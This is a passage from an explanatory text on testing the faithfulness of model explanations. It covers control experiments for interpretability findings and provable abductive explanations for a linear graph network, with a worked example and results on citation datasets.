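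The investigator repeats the whole procedure with the same search, prior and reader. The reader should not know which model is which. Each control detects a different error.

| Control | Error it can reveal | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | The prior or the reader supplies the pattern | The pattern depends on the trained weights but never matters on real inputs |
| Shuffled labels | The pattern reflects common inputs, whatever their labels | The reader draws too broad a rule from a real pattern |
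| New starting points for the search | One way of getting a high score looks like the whole rule | The prior adds the same pattern every time |
| Retrained copies of the model | The pattern comes from leftover starting weights | All the copies share the same artefact |
| Predictions written in advance | The rule is vague, or the reader adjusts it afterwards | The rule fails on inputs that nobody chose |

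The unused blood test in the invented hospital model shows why one control is not enough. The test's high weight was left over from before training. Networks with random weights would weight other features most heavily, so the pattern would change and the rule would pass the first control. Retraining the model from new starting weights would expose the error, because the blood test's weight would differ each time. But retrained copies may also learn different rules, so a pattern that appears in only one copy could still describe that copy correctly.

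Few studies test whether their explanations stay consistent when conditions change, for example with new random starting values. Only two of the 19 works listed by Proszewska and Siddharth did. Geng and colleagues tested LogicXGNN this way and found that its fragments were 67% consistent across runs on the Mutagenicity dataset, compared with 37.5% for GraphTrail's.

A failed control also needs interpretation. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), one method's highlighting hardly changed when the researchers randomised the last three layers of a photograph classifier. They attribute this to a numerical problem in which very large values from the other layers outweigh the effect of those three. The highlighting did not reflect the last layers, but it could still have depended on the rest of the network.

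*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the random-weight control a low bar. Several incompatible explanations may pass it and fit the model equally well on the available inputs. To choose between them, an investigator has to find inputs on which the explanations make different predictions.

Someone who has only the written rule could predict the model's answers to 20 new inputs, and should write the predictions down before seeing the outputs. The inputs should include near misses and be in random order, with ten for each answer. Someone guessing by coin toss has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. A second reader who knows only the name of the class should make predictions too, because if that reader does equally well, the rule has added nothing.

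### Proof for small models

The simplest way to prove that a rule matches a model is to run both on every possible input and compare the outputs. This was feasible for the number network, which has 12,769 possible inputs, and would be feasible for a model with 20 yes-or-no features, which has about a million. A model with 100 such features has about $10^{30}$ possible inputs, too many to run, so a proof has to use the model's structure.

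An abductive explanation is a smallest set of input values that guarantees the model's answer, whatever the other values are. "Smallest" here means that no value can be left out of the set without losing the guarantee. Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, compute such sets for a graph network that is linear apart from the final choice of class. The network classifies documents in a citation graph by the words in each document and its neighbours. Each word adds a fixed amount $\delta_i$ to the lead of the winning class over a rival. If the explanation $H$ keeps certain words, the smallest lead that deleting other words can leave is:

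$$\text{worst lead} = \sum_{i \in H} \delta_i + \sum_{i \notin H} \min(0, \delta_i)$$

The second sum covers the worst case for the words outside $H$, in which those that help the winning class disappear and those that hurt it stay. If the result is nonnegative for every rival, the words in $H$ are sufficient.

Suppose there is one rival and four words contribute 5, 3, 1 and −2. The program starts with all four in $H$ and tries to drop each in turn. Without the 1, the worst lead is 5 + 3 − 2 = 6. Without the 3 as well, it is 5 − 2 = 3. The −2 can also leave $H$, because the second sum includes it anyway. Dropping the 5 would reduce the worst lead to −2, so the 5 must stay, and that word alone guarantees the answer. The order matters, as in the earlier example with three features. If the program tried to drop the 5 first, only the 3 would remain in $H$.

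Cavalcante and Rocha's guarantee covers only deletions of words already present, so adding a new word that strongly favours the rival could still change the answer. At one point they say the guarantee covers every setting of the other values, but their formula does not support this.

A decision tree turns the explanations of single documents into general rules. It predicts the network's answer for each document from the words in that document's explanation and whether each word comes from the document itself, a neighbour or a neighbour's neighbour.

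| Dataset | Fidelity | Number of rules | Median size of one explanation | Largest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAShapes (artificial) | 100% | 6 | 2 | 31 |
| Cora (citations) | 90.7% | 77 | 32 | 2,426 |
| Citeseer (citations) | 83.5% | 72 | 35 | 1,238 |
| PubMed (citations) | 99.9% | 31 | 292 | 45,288 |

Cavalcante and Rocha acknowledge that the proof does not apply to the general rules. The tree fits the network well but not exactly, and on Citeseer the two disagree on about one document in six. The fidelity figures also need caution, because a rule's conditions may reveal the answer it is supposed to predict. A condition holds only if a word is part of the document's own explanation, and computing that explanation for a new document requires first running the network to find the answer being explained.

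Each size in the table is a number of word-document pairs. A person could read the typical explanation for Cora, but not one with 45,288 pairs. Computing these explanations is feasible because the network is linear, so one formula gives the worst case. Azzolin and colleagues describe finding explanations with this kind of guarantee as intractable for graph classifiers in general. Cavalcante and Rocha suggest training a linear network to imitate a more complex one and explaining the imitation. The proof would then apply to the imitation, and the investigator would still have to measure how closely it matches the original network on sampled inputs.
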